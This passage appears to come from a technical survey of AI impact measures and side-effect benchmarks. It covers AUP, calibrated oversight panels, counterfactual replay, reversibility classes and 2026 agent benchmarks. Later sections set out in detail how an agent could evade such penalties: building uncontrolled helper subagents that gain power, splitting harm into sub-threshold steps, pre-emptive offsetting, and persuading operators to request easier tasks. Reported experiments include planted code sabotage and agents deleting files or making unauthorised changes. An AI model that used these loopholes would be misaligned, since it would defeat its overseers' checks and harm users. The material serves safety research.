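The gridworlds in which AUP kept boxes out of corners were small enough to list every state in a table. In 2020, Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tried the method in SafeLife, a game with large, randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton in which patterns of live cells persist, move, grow or die out by fixed rules. The SafeLife agent earns points for tasks such as building patterns in marked places or clearing unwanted ones, and it can easily destroy other patterns in the process.

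SafeLife has too many states to give each one a random value, as the gridworld experiments did. The researchers instead trained a neural network to compress pictures of the game into a very short numerical code, and used a random function of that code as the auxiliary reward. The agent then learned how well it could pursue this reward. Their paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, reports that one such reward was enough for the agent to complete its tasks and avoid many side effects, with only a modest loss of performance.

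That result is better than one might expect, since a goal that gives every exact state its own random value is hardly affected by one broken vase among many. A goal based on a compressed picture may be affected more because it depends on how the level looks overall. But the penalty now relied on learned estimates, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Designers still had no rule for choosing the penalty weight, and SafeLife was still a game in which the agent could safely do nothing.

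### Overseers in place of value functions

Overman and Bayati (2026) list three weaknesses of AUP. It requires computing a value function for every auxiliary goal, which measures how well the agent could pursue that goal. It also offers no principled way to choose the penalty's weight and no guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, has a panel of overseers score a stronger agent's proposed actions, and it replaces both the value functions and the fixed weight.

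Any function that returns a number can serve as an overseer. It could be a small language model that rates how suspicious a code change looks, a rule that counts edited files, or one of AUP's original value functions. If qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a in state s, and a₀ is a cautious default, the penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system then picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λₜ · Δ(s, a), where U is the agent's estimate of how useful the action is.

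The overseers don't have to agree about what is good. But the penalty uses the absolute value of the difference in ratings, so if an overseer rates the default 6 out of 10, a code change rated 9 is penalized as much as one rated 3. The penalty also now measures how differently the overseers judge two proposals, rather than how much two worlds differ, so an effect that none of them can see adds nothing to it.

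The weight λₜ changes with experience. After each action, the system receives a loss ℓₜ between 0 (harmless) and 1, and adjusts the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designers will tolerate and η (eta) is the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore offsets nineteen harmless ones, so the weight stops drifting when one action in twenty is harmful and falls when fewer are.

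A guarantee follows because the weight can't keep rising. Suppose that at some weight λ̄ the penalty outweighs any possible gain in utility, so the agent always takes the default, and that the default is harmless. The weight then never exceeds λ̄ by more than one step. Adding up all the adjustments shows that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting weight. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

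But the second term can shrink slowly. In the coding experiment described below, the largest possible gain in utility is 11/12. If the overseers give whole-number scores, the smallest penalty above zero is 0.1, which puts λ̄ at about 9.2. With a 5% target, the loss is then guaranteed only to stay below 15.5% after 300 tasks, and lowering that bound to 6% takes about 3,200 tasks. If late feedback can leave a harmful action undiscovered for 100 more tasks, the bound rises by another 100/n, which is 33 percentage points after 300 tasks and 1 point after 10,000.

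The proof also assumes that every action except the default receives some penalty. If all the overseers gave a sabotaged patch exactly the scores they gave the default, its penalty would be zero at any weight, so the penalty could not prevent it.

The coding experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, one in 9 to 12 turns, one in 5 to 8 and one in 1 to 4. A patch's utility was its number of turns divided by 12, and the patch with the fewest turns was the default. With probability one half, the researchers secretly told the agent to plant a vulnerability in the patch that took the most turns, such as a flaw that lets outsiders run their own database commands. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after reading it alongside four randomly chosen files from the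 project. The researchers didn't tell these copies what sabotage to look for.

| How the system chose a patch | Sabotaged patches deployed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Calibrated, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the longest effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

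The rate of sabotage stays close to most of the targets, but this is weak evidence that the overseers recognise sabotage well, because most of the control seems to come from the thermostat. If a designer ignored the overseers and, for each problem, chose the longest effort with a probability of 9% and the default otherwise, about 5% of the deployed patches would be sabotaged and the agent would solve about 13.5% of the problems. The calibrated system solved 14.3%, or about two more problems out of 300. At the 25% target, random choice would solve 18.5% and the calibrated system solved 19.7%. In a repeat with OpenAI's models, even a single overseer kept the rate of sabotage within about two points of each target.

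The calibrated system's main advantage appears when conditions change. In another test, the researchers raised the probability of sabotage from 20% to 80% for the middle 100 of 300 tasks. With a 5% target, the calibrated system deployed sabotaged patches in 6.1% of those tasks, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

Overman and Bayati also tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures where players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Each of five overseers assessed one kind of wrong, such as dishonesty or unfairness. These games have no way to do nothing, so the default was the option that broke the fewest ethical rules. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 15% target cut the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% with no clear loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target cut it from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the agent lost about a quarter of its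 reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the games and counted the violations, in separate calls, so a wrong it recognised in neither role would go uncounted.

To compare their method with AUP, the researchers returned to a gridworld, with 120 squares and eight species that flourish in summer and thin out in winter. The agent causes harm whenever it enters an occupied square. When both methods caused harm on about 23% of steps, the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70, against 62 for AUP with a fixed weight. In one 70-step run per season, the calibrated agent did less harm than AUP in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), when it moved around more. Its total harm was slightly higher, at 116 against 107.

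Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is better suited to limiting a long-run rate of harm than to preventing very rare catastrophes. The weight rises after each loss, so it helps little if the first loss is the catastrophe. Someone also has to detect each loss, which was easy in the coding experiment because the researchers had planted the vulnerabilities themselves.

### Running the world in which the agent does nothing

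A coding agent often works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment that its designers can copy. They can run the agent in one copy, leave another idle for the same length of time, and compare the two. This lets them measure the do-nothing world directly instead of predicting it with a model. If nobody else is using the sandbox, the idle copy hardly changes, so the starting-state and inaction baselines, which led to opposite behaviour in the sushi restaurant, are nearly the same.

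Designers can examine single steps in a similar way, using *counterfactual replay*. They log every command, restore the saved starting state, and run the log again with one command left out. Suppose an agent creates a folder, deletes an old log file, and saves a report in the folder. Replaying the run without the deletion shows that its only effect was to remove the log file.

Replaying the run without the first command is less informative, because the third command then has no folder to save the report to and fails. The real agent would have noticed and saved the report elsewhere. Designers can instead let the agent continue from the altered state rather than follow the log. But a language model may make different choices each time it runs, so they need many runs to separate the effect of the missing step from chance. Replay can also miss duplicated effects. If two commands delete the same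 file, the file is still deleted when either one is left out.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a simpler kind of replay to find where a safety gate would have paused 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents. They count pauses to the end of each run, but an early refusal might have changed everything after it, so they don't claim to know what harm the gate would have prevented.

Replay fails once an action reaches an outside system. Designers can restore a customer database, but they can't undo the effect of an email that a customer has read. Resending the email would affect the customer again, and a fake mail server doesn't reproduce the customer's reply or anything else the customer does. Restoring a checkpoint is also risky, because the agent may repeat an action that has already affected the outside world. ACRFence, a system that Waghmare and Sufi discuss, records irreversible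 effects and uses the record to limit what a restored agent may retry.

A company also cannot run its live systems both with and without the agent, so outside the sandbox it has to predict what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Chen lists a simulator, a causal model of the environment, and estimates from the logs of earlier runs as possible substitutes for a real comparison.

### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

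*Task Success Is Not Enough* replays agents' actions in 201 office tasks, a benchmark called SABench. Each task comes with a set A of changes that the user has authorised, plus a few that count as necessary bookkeeping. A program extracts the set W of changes that the agent successfully made and replays them on the starting state to see whether they achieved the goal. Whatever the user didn't authorise counts as collateral damage:

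collateral damage = W \ A

where the backslash means "without". The tasks contain four kinds of trap:

| Trap | Example of a request | Unauthorised change | Share of runs with collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when there are two | Forwarding either one without asking | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer about an outage | Also commenting on the internal ticket | 11.0% |
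| Mis-targeting | Reply to the latest request for a packet | Replying to an older or similar email | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Move a meeting to 11am | Sending unrequested invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

Ambiguous tasks therefore account for much of both the overall rate of 15.2% and the 12.8% rate among runs that met the goal. The benchmark counts ambiguous tasks as met because they have no goal to check. Without them, the 12.8% rate falls to 4.1%. About half of the runs with collateral damage affected someone outside the workspace.

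Success at the task did not reliably predict whether an agent would avoid unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Collateral damage was also more common when the target belonged to an email thread, a recurring series or a group of linked tickets (22.1% of runs) than when it stood alone (9.4%).

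Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closer to an inaction baseline in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*. In their 7,400 tasks, built from 115 software projects, an agent must write a function, add, move or delete files, or run or test existing code. They find unwanted changes to files by comparing the project afterwards with the original and excluding the changes the task required. Nobody else edits the project in the meantime, so the original is what an idle agent would have left. They don't count temporary files that the agent removes before finishing.

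When the task was only to run or test a function, Claude Code created files that nobody had requested in 79.0% of runs. Many of these were probably test scripts that a user could simply delete. More worryingly, smolagents, another coding agent, deleted files it shouldn't have in 24.0% of file-management runs with GPT-5. The highest rate in the study, 98.5%, is the share of runs in which an agent read too few of the relevant files or too many others, which isn't evidence of side effects. A language model judged this and three more of the 11 measures.

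The software around the model made a large difference. Three agents ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but OpenHands made needless changes to the computer's setup in 53.0% of the run-or-test tasks, compared with 11.0% for smolagents and 5.0% for Agno. Adding rules to the prompt to make agents more careful had little effect. The average rate of misbehaviour went from 12.8% to 13.0% for smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% for OpenHands. Do and colleagues reduced these averages to 6.1% for smolagents and 12.3% for OpenHands by choosing a few rules and specialised tools for each task, such as a tool that can edit only one function. This approach makes damage harder to cause, whereas an impact penalty would reduce the agent's reward for causing it.

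*VeriHarm-Bench* tests for one specific harm in each task. In one example, a user wants a script that appends file 2 to file 1, renumbers the lines, and doesn't append the same content again if it runs twice. The agent meets the last requirement by emptying file 2. The merged file is correct, but the user has lost file 2. Four agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed an average of 95.1% of the 150 tasks. They completed 37.0% without causing the harm and 58.2% while causing it.

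Those figures don't describe everyday work. To build the benchmark, one model repeatedly reworded ordinary tasks and wrote a test for a harm that each new wording might provoke. The researchers kept a task only if a weaker agent had completed it and caused the harm, then selected the best 150 of 1,046. Human reviewers checked 25 of the selected tasks and judged 16% invalid. However, each task's test covers only one harm, and the benchmark misses anything the agent reverses before the end, such as a temporary loosening of file permissions.

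Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, also searched for wordings that lead to harmful actions, this time by agents that operate a desktop computer. Language models reworded harmless instructions for up to ten rounds, based on what the agent had done in earlier rounds. Other models checked that each request still sounded realistic and innocent. In one case, an agent told to set up a restricted account turned on password logins for the whole machine.

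The search drew harmful behaviour from Claude Haiku 4.5 in up to 72.5% of the operating-system scenarios and from Claude Opus 4.5 in 85.0% of a smaller sample. For Haiku, the researchers counted only tasks on which it had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. An agent that causes harm one time in ten would pass that check 59% of the time. Jones and colleagues then gave 117 instructions that had led to harm to seven agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of these instructions led to harm at least once. An automated judge decided what counted as harm by inferring what the user would have wanted, and human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the cases they checked.

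### Permission as a baseline

Most of these benchmarks measure whether an agent exceeded what its user authorised or intended, not how far the world differs from one in which the agent did nothing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* presents its lists of authorised changes as a default that others can check, not as the right boundary in every case.

In the merged-files example, the agent changed two files that would have stayed the same if it had done nothing. An impact penalty would apply to both changes, so its weight would have to be low enough to allow the merge but high enough to prevent the deletion of file 2. A list of authorised changes needs no weight because it includes the merge and leaves out the deletion.

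SABench also avoids several earlier difficulties. It counts only the agent's own changes, so the agent has no reason to stop colleagues from editing their records. An unauthorised change counts even if the agent later reverses it, so the agent gains nothing by offsetting. A log of emails and calendar entries also doesn't include the moved air molecules that saturate a physical measure.

But someone has to write the list of permissions. The SABench researchers did this for 201 tasks, but a real user types one sentence and leaves the rest unsaid. In the ambiguous requests, any action before a clarifying question is a violation, so what counts as a violation depends heavily on how the list treats what the user didn't say. A list of permissions is much shorter than a list of human values, but it has to be rewritten for every task.

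*Task Success Is Not Enough* states that its measure records whether an agent kept to its authorisation, not how much harm it did. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete an old backup, and neither of them realises that it holds the only copy of 10,000 customer records. Because the deletion was authorised, the measure records no collateral damage, while a comparison with inaction would show 10,000 missing records. An unrequested comment on an internal ticket and a confidential email to the wrong client both count as violations, even though the email could do much more harm.

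Designers could combine the two approaches in a sandbox by listing everything that differs from the idle copy and excluding the changes the user authorised. The remaining differences are causal leakage, with the user's authorisation as the list of permitted variables. They would still have to check the size of the authorised changes, or they would miss the lost backup.

### Which actions can be undone?

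Neither baseline distinguishes a change that someone can reverse in a minute from a permanent one. Waghmare and Sufi address this by sorting an agent's available actions into five classes, R0 to R4. R0 actions only read information. R1 actions allow exact restoration of the earlier state, and R2 actions leave a limited difference that the person or system responsible has agreed to accept. Destructive actions within a closed system go into R3 by default. R4 includes sending information to outsiders, as well as any action the classifier doesn't recognise.

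An action qualifies for R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the actor already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The last condition rules out disclosure, because deleting a public message doesn't make its readers forget it.

Relative reachability would use a model of the environment to calculate what an agent can still restore. In Waghmare and Sufi's approach, people instead declare this in advance for each tool, with rules for different uses of the same tool. They classified 536 tools, putting 333 in R0 and 115 of the remaining 203 in R4. The labels are drafts they wrote with help from AI. When one of the researchers later reviewed 148 tools, approving mostly AI-suggested ratings, only 75 of the ratings matched the original labels.

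A gate can use the classes to decide when an agent must ask for approval. By default, the agent must ask before any action in R2, R3 or R4. Waghmare and Sufi compared this gate with a simpler rule that asks before every action that writes something. The recorded runs included 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action. In each, planted instructions had misled the agent. The gate would have paused all 29, and the simpler rule 18. The gate would have paused the other 11 because it treats web visits as a way for private data to leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, so sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce interruptions.

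The experiments with files and databases also show that undoing an action can cause new damage. If an agent edits a file and a colleague then adds a paragraph, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also deletes the colleague's paragraph. If an agent creates a database table and someone else adds a row, removing the table destroys that row. Both undos return the system to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted, so a starting-state baseline would give them a perfect score. A method that merged the two sets of edits kept the colleague's work when they were in separate paragraphs, but it couldn't resolve overlapping edits.

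### Side effects in an insurance contract

Chen's insurance scheme, which charges an agent for the risk it adds compared with a safe default, has to specify which actions to charge for. The definition combines an inaction baseline, a list of variables and a test of reversibility. A contract designates certain external parts of the environment, such as financial ledgers, databases, security permissions and messages to other people. If E stands for the state of one of these parts, an action a has a side effect when, for at least one of them,

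P(Eₜ₊₁ | do(a)) ≠ P(Eₜ₊₁ | do(Ø))

and the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change by itself. The contract sets the limits on time and cost that decide what counts as free and immediate. An agent's private reasoning never counts, however long it goes on.

The contract doesn't include the weather, so this definition avoids saturation, but it also ignores damage to anything else the contract leaves out. It compares only the next state, so it would miss a payment that the agent schedules for midnight unless the contract designated the scheduler as well as the ledger. It also doesn't count a change that the agent could easily reverse, even if the agent never does.

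For actions that do count, the penalty depends on the running total within a category, such as one company's payments in one currency over a month. If Φ(x) is the penalty for a total exposure x, each action's penalty is the increase in Φ it causes. With Φ(x) = x²/10,000, one payment of $200 adds 4, and two payments of $100 add 1 and 3, so splitting the payment doesn't reduce the penalty. But if the agent could make each $100 payment through a different company, the total penalty would be only 2. Chen therefore recommends treating companies under common control as one.

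The agent starts with a budget for these charges. Before each action, a gate compares a cautious estimate of the action's charge with the remaining budget. If the estimate is higher, the gate blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or refers the decision to a person. Chen proves that if all the estimates are at least as high as the true charges with 95% probability, the true charges will stay within the budget with at least that probability.

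## How could a capable agent satisfy the measure and still do great damage?

Chen's budget is only as good as the penalties counted against it, and any impact penalty gives an agent a reason to look for plans that the formula penalizes too little. Suppose a formula penalizes nearly all plans correctly but gives a penalty of zero to one plan in a million, each of them harmful. An agent that considers ten random plans will almost never find one of these, but an agent that considers ten million has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one. It will probably choose that plan too, because a plan that earns the full task reward without any penalty tends to score higher than plans that are penalized for what they change.

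Yudkowsky expects the best plan under a penalty to resemble the plan that would have been best without it, adjusted to fit some special case that doesn't count as impact. A more intelligent agent can think of more special cases, so a measure that works on a weak agent may fail on a strong one.

### Holding the world still

The plan with the lowest penalty may be very strange. With the starting-state baseline, freezing all matter in place would score perfectly. With the inaction baseline, the ideal is a world that follows its predicted course in every respect except the task. An AI might cure cancer and then kill enough people to return the death rate to its predicted level, or paint the cars pink and then damage people's eyesight so that nobody notices. In Yudkowsky's extreme example, an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything on course. He thinks giving an AI a huge penalty that covers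 the whole world is an obvious way to build something that exerts a lot of power.

The best reply so far is that the agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing, but this works only if the penalty weight is high enough. Suppose a task earns 50 points and its lasting effects incur a penalty of 0.1 points at each of the next 1,000 steps. The agent could cancel those effects by building a system that controls the surroundings, which would incur a penalty of 30 points. Doing the task alone scores −50, doing nothing scores 0, and doing the task with the control system scores 20, so the agent builds the system. Doubling the weight raises the penalty for building the system to 60, so the agent does nothing. The designer therefore has to make the penalty for control larger than the task's reward, and at that weight the agent won't do any task with such lasting effects.

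After an accident, the agent is also penalized for doing nothing. If it spills a chemical, the inaction baseline is a world without the spill, so it keeps incurring a penalty even if it stands still. Penalizing only the largest difference at any moment removes the incentive to force the world back toward that baseline. But once the spill has set the largest difference at 5, the agent can do further damage, changing anything else by up to 5, without adding to its penalty.

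AUP gives some protection here because machinery that can keep the world from changing also makes the agent more capable, which AUP penalizes. Relative reachability penalizes only losses and has a different weakness. An agent with advanced enough technology could dismantle a town and keep a complete record of it, and the intact town would still count as reachable because the agent could rebuild it. Without discounting, the penalty might be close to zero even though the townspeople would have lost everything in the meantime.

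### Two agents that would replace each other

Armstrong also noticed that two agents can each have no measured impact while changing a great deal together. Suppose two robots paint a city's 1,000 cars pink, and either would paint them all if the other did nothing. Each robot compares the result with a world in which it does nothing. That world also has 1,000 pink cars, so each robot's measured impact is zero, even though there would be no pink cars if neither had acted.

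This problem affects any measure whose baseline switches off one agent at a time, including coarse-graining and AUP. The starting-state baseline would count all 1,000 cars, but it would also bring back interference.

A better reply is to switch off both robots in the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein's start signal could do this if one signal started every copy. The designer must then decide how much to penalize each robot. If each is penalized for all 1,000 cars, neither can lower its penalty by stopping, because the other would finish the job. The designer could instead average each robot's contribution over the two possible starting orders. The first robot to start accounts for 1,000 cars and the second for none, so each is penalized for 500. This requires the designer to know which systems would step in. If the stand-in belongs to a rival company, no single signal controls both robots.

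An agent might also create this situation itself by building, in the first round of work, a backup that acts only if the agent stops. Yudkowsky explains that the backup needn't count as extra impact, because the two together go through the same steps as the agent would have alone. In the second round each has a replacement, so each measures its own impact as minimal.

An inaction baseline that starts before the first round detects this, because nobody builds the backup in its do-nothing world. Inaction rollouts can detect it too, if they extend to the later task and predict it correctly. They then show the backup doing the work while the agent idles, so the measure penalizes the agent when it builds the backup. But if the baseline restarts after every reward, as Krakovna suggests for tasks like saving the vase, the backup is already part of the do-nothing world when the second round begins.

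### Building a helper

An agent could also stop working altogether and leave everything to a second agent that it has built, which researchers call a *subagent*. Armstrong has studied these helpers in most detail. In *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, he shows that they can defeat every deviation measure under the stepwise inaction baseline. An agent that does nothing is in the same state as its baseline, so its penalty is zero. Once it has built a helper, it can do nothing forever and never pay for anything the helper does. (This assumes a deterministic world and no rollouts.)

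The only remaining penalty is for building the helper. Armstrong's simplest example of how to avoid that penalty under AUP, in *Appendix*, is a robot in a long corridor. The robot earns its reward by pressing a blue button at the far end. Its auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting. Any robot that steps on a glowing square in one of the corridor's alcoves can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

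The robot starts two moves from a glowing square, so it could be on the red button in three turns. With γ at 0.9, its ability to achieve the auxiliary goal is 0.9³, or 0.729. Moving one step closer raises this to 0.81, for a penalty of 0.081, and moving one step away lowers it to 0.656, for a penalty of 0.073. AUP works as intended up to this point, because if the weight is high, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a glowing square, and presses the blue button without ever learning to teleport.

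But suppose there are robot parts within reach. The robot can then do the following:

1. It assembles a helper without moving closer to a glowing square or further away. Its own fastest way to the red button is still to walk to the square, so its measured ability stays at 0.729 and it pays nothing.
2. It switches the helper on. The helper doesn't shorten the robot's own route to the red button, so there is still no penalty.
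3. The robot does nothing from then on, which keeps the stepwise penalty at zero.
4. The helper steps onto a glowing square, gains the power to teleport and goes straight to the blue button.

Building the helper is worthwhile if walking to the blue button would take at least three turns longer. Armstrong adds that if the robot has to press the button in person, the helper can cripple the robot as needed and then carry it there.

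The trick works more generally because AUP measures what the agent could achieve *if* it started pursuing an auxiliary goal. The agent can give its helper a rule: if I ever start pursuing one of those goals, take yourself apart, and otherwise do whatever serves the task. For each auxiliary goal i,

Qᵢ(s, build) = Qᵢ(s, Ø)

The left side assumes that the agent pursues goal i after building the helper. The helper would then take itself apart, leaving the agent where it would have been without one, so the penalty for building the helper is zero. In reality the agent never pursues goal i, so the helper never takes itself apart.

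Giving the helper the agent's own formula, penalty included, doesn't restrain it either. The penalty still refers to the original agent's abilities, so the helper can become as powerful as it likes as long as it keeps those abilities steady. Armstrong describes an extreme case in which the helper locks the original agent in a box and promises to obey certain orders that the agent will never give.

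### What a different baseline changes

Krakovna pointed out to Armstrong that the problem depends on the baseline as well as the measure. With an inaction baseline that runs from the start of the episode, an idle agent can still be penalized, so a helper isn't automatically free to do whatever it likes.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong puts a robot eight turns from a red button and penalises it for getting any closer. The direct route to its goal, a blue button, passes near the red one, so the robot takes a winding corridor, which takes 28 turns. If the robot builds a helper, the helper can take the direct route in nine turns. The helper passes within one move of the red button, but this adds no penalty, because the penalty depends only on the robot, which is still eight turns away. Using a helper is therefore faster if building it takes fewer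 than 19 turns.

The helper still can't press the red button, though. If it were going to, the robot could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, so the robot's measured ability would rise. A rule against becoming *able* to do something therefore turns into a rule against *doing* it. In the corridor, the helper may learn to teleport as long as it doesn't teleport to the red button. Armstrong concludes that AUP roughly becomes the "twenty billion questions" approach.

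The robot also has to give up control of the helper. If it could shout "go south" as the helper passed the red button, and the helper obeyed, that would count as the robot's own ability. A penalty on power can therefore encourage an agent to build a helper it can't control.

Relative reachability holds up better with this baseline because it penalises losses. Suppose there is only one set of legs, and the robot gives them to an independent helper. The robot can no longer reach places it could have reached before, so it pays. It can avoid this by building an obedient helper, because sending the helper somewhere preserves the robot's options. But relative reachability never discouraged the agent from gaining power in the first place. Armstrong's results for the three measures are:

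| Measure | Stepwise baseline without rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | A helper removes the penalty | The helper's changes count like the agent's own |
| Relative reachability | A helper removes the penalty | The agent still has to keep its options |
| AUP | A helper removes the penalty | A helper removes most of the penalty, so it can gain power |

Adding inaction rollouts to the stepwise baseline gives results like those in the right-hand column. A rollout predicts what happens if the agent idles, and an agent with a helper actually idles, so the prediction includes what the helper will do. Armstrong accepts that this amounts to an inaction baseline starting when the agent builds the helper. The rollout must use the policy the agent will actually follow. Otherwise, the agent can program the helper to behave well only while the agent follows the policy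 used in the rollout.

### Can designers close the loophole?

One commenter on *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* suggests choosing auxiliary goals that any helper would affect. For example, one goal could reward reaching any state except the one just before the agent built the helper. In a world where nothing else moves, the rollout without a helper stays in that state and the rollout with a helper leaves it, so the agent incurs a penalty. Armstrong replies that this penalty must also be larger than the penalty for other useful actions. A helper can adjust the agent's abilities very precisely, so building one may incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the task. The suggestion also seems to depend on nothing else moving, since on a busy street the state changes within a second whether or not anyone builds a helper.

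Designers could try to add the helper's abilities to the penalty, but they would first have to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong's counterexample is a boulder that the robot sets rolling past the red button towards the blue one. The boulder does the same job as a helper, but it makes no sense to ask what it could achieve if it decided to turn south. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* compares the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase. People use complicated rules to settle such questions, and the commenter expects a robust impact measure to need similar complexity. Turner disagrees, calling responsibility a red herring and pointing to evidence that simple measures work in complex environments, although that evidence comes from agents far too simple to design a helper.

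In his comments on *Appendix*, Turner calls the loophole the main open problem in impact measurement. He proposes replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task and penalising the agent for becoming better able to do it. The agent could then no longer keep its measured ability steady while becoming much better at its task. It would gain nothing by building a helper that held its ability to do the task at the old level. In a gridworld with an off switch, an agent with this penalty disabled the switch only at penalty weights of 0.125 or less, while an agent with a simple form of AUP did so at weights up to 1.

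Armstrong described a way around this too, though Turner says someone called Ofer pointed it out first. Suppose building a helper takes ten turns. The agent programs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn before starting the task if the helper is ready on time, but to start at once if it is ready a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for one turn then have the same expected value at every step, so the penalty, which compares those two choices, stays at zero. Turner largely accepted the objection. Critics also noted that the new version no longer protects vases or anything else unrelated to the agent's power, and that the agent may switch between doing nothing and pursuing the task without restraint as the penalty's weight changes.

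It isn't clear how easily a real agent could build such a helper. Armstrong regards the building stage as the most debatable part of his argument, because the agent may have to use up materials and time without changing its ability to achieve many different goals. But the agent doesn't need to keep the penalty at exactly zero, only below the penalty for doing the job itself. It also doesn't need a helper if it can restrict its own future actions, as the robot with the red and blue buttons did, so AUP would still have the underlying fault without any helpers.

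### Acting early to make later work look harmless

An agent that works on one task after another may use the first to reduce the impact penalties for the others. Yudkowsky's weather-control system would do this. If building it adds 20 points to the agent's penalty, and each of 100 later tasks would otherwise add 3 points for its effect on the weather, the agent lowers its total penalty by 280 points.

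One remedy is to have the agent consider only its present task, perhaps by using a separate copy for each task. But Yudkowsky points out that the backup problem seems to require the opposite, since the agent should be penalized for building a backup that will hide its impact later. Designers may be able to meet both requirements if the penalty for the present task covers everything the agent's present actions will cause, however late, while its score for that task leaves out the penalties for its future actions. The agent then has no reason to build a weather machine to reduce later penalties, but it is still penalized for what the machine does.

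An agent could reduce its penalty by influencing what its operators ask for. Suppose it expects them to request a job worth 10 points with a penalty of 8, but could persuade them to request another worth 10 with a penalty of 1. Persuading them gains it 7 points, minus any penalty for the persuasion itself, and a few well-chosen sentences hardly change anything physical. The operators might give up a valuable medical project because the agent kept stressing its risks. If they can exempt certain effects from the penalty, the agent also gains by talking them into exemptions they will regret. Leaving future tasks out of its score removes most of this incentive. For decisions within the present task, designers could use a path-specific objective, so that the agent plans as if it couldn't change what its operators ask for.

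### Many steps below the limit

An agent can also do great damage through actions that are each too small to be penalised. Suppose it pumps water from a lake, and the penalty ignores any action that lowers the lake by less than 1 centimetre. The agent lowers the lake by 0.8 centimetres an hour. After 500 hours, or about three weeks, the lake is 4 metres lower. With the stepwise baseline, each hour's pumping is measured from the level at the end of the previous hour, so the difference is always 0.8 centimetres and the agent incurs no penalty. With the inaction baseline, the lake is compared with one that the agent never touched, so the difference passes the limit in the second hour.

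Removing the limit helps if the penalty is proportional to the change. At 1 point per centimetre, the total penalty for lowering the lake is 400 points however the agent divides the work. But if the designers square each change to discourage large actions especially, the penalty for lowering the lake all at once is 400², or 160,000 points, while the total for 500 steps of 0.8 centimetres is only 500 × 0.8², or 320 points.

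Turner addressed a related problem in an early version of AUP. In his example, pressing a button adds 0.1 points to the penalty and is expected to bring 0.5 points of utility. The agent would never plan more than five presses. But if the presses keep failing, it can make a new plan each time and go on pressing indefinitely, because the penalty applies only to future actions. His fix was to count past impacts toward the penalty too, resetting the total only after a very long period, such as 100 years.

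Chen's running totals do the same for payments. With a running total, though, a useful agent eventually uses up its budget. If reversing a change restores some of the budget, the agent has a reason for offsetting. If it doesn't, an agent that opens and closes the same door every day will at some point have to stop. A running total for one lake also doesn't prevent the agent from taking 0.8 centimetres from each of 500 lakes.

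### Would an agent that looks for adequate plans be safer?

The failures with the lake and the two painting robots require little clever planning. The first happens mainly because the baseline restarts after every step, and the second mainly because the baseline switches off only one robot. Helpers exploit both parts of the formula. The stepwise baseline lets them do anything, and a deviation measure based on the agent's own abilities lets them gain power even with the inaction baseline. The weather machine is different because the agent would probably find it only by searching very hard for a higher score.

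*Mild optimisation* means looking for an adequate plan instead of the best one, as Yudkowsky recommends for each step of an AI's reasoning. Suppose 1% of all plans are adequate and one in a million exploits a loophole. An agent that picks an adequate plan at random has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting the loophole, while an agent that looks for the best of ten million plans is almost certain to find it. Over 1,000 tasks, the mild agent's risk can rise to about 10%, so mild optimisation reduces the danger without removing it.

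The calculation assumes that loopholes are rare among the plans the agent considers. That seems reasonable for a machine that controls the weather, but software commonly gets a job done by starting another program. The new program also might not optimise mildly. An agent that accepts any adequate plan may accept one that builds a second agent to find the best plan, since that would certainly be adequate. Armstrong had already judged that simply building an agent that settles for "good enough" was unlikely to limit impact.

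Designers also have to decide what score is adequate after subtracting the penalty. Suppose honest plans for a task score at most 6, because any useful work changes something and is penalized for it, while a plan that uses a loophole scores 9.9. The agent will usually settle for an honest plan if 5 points are enough, but if the designers require 8, only plans that use loopholes will qualify.

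## Can a low-impact agent be useful without being taught human values?

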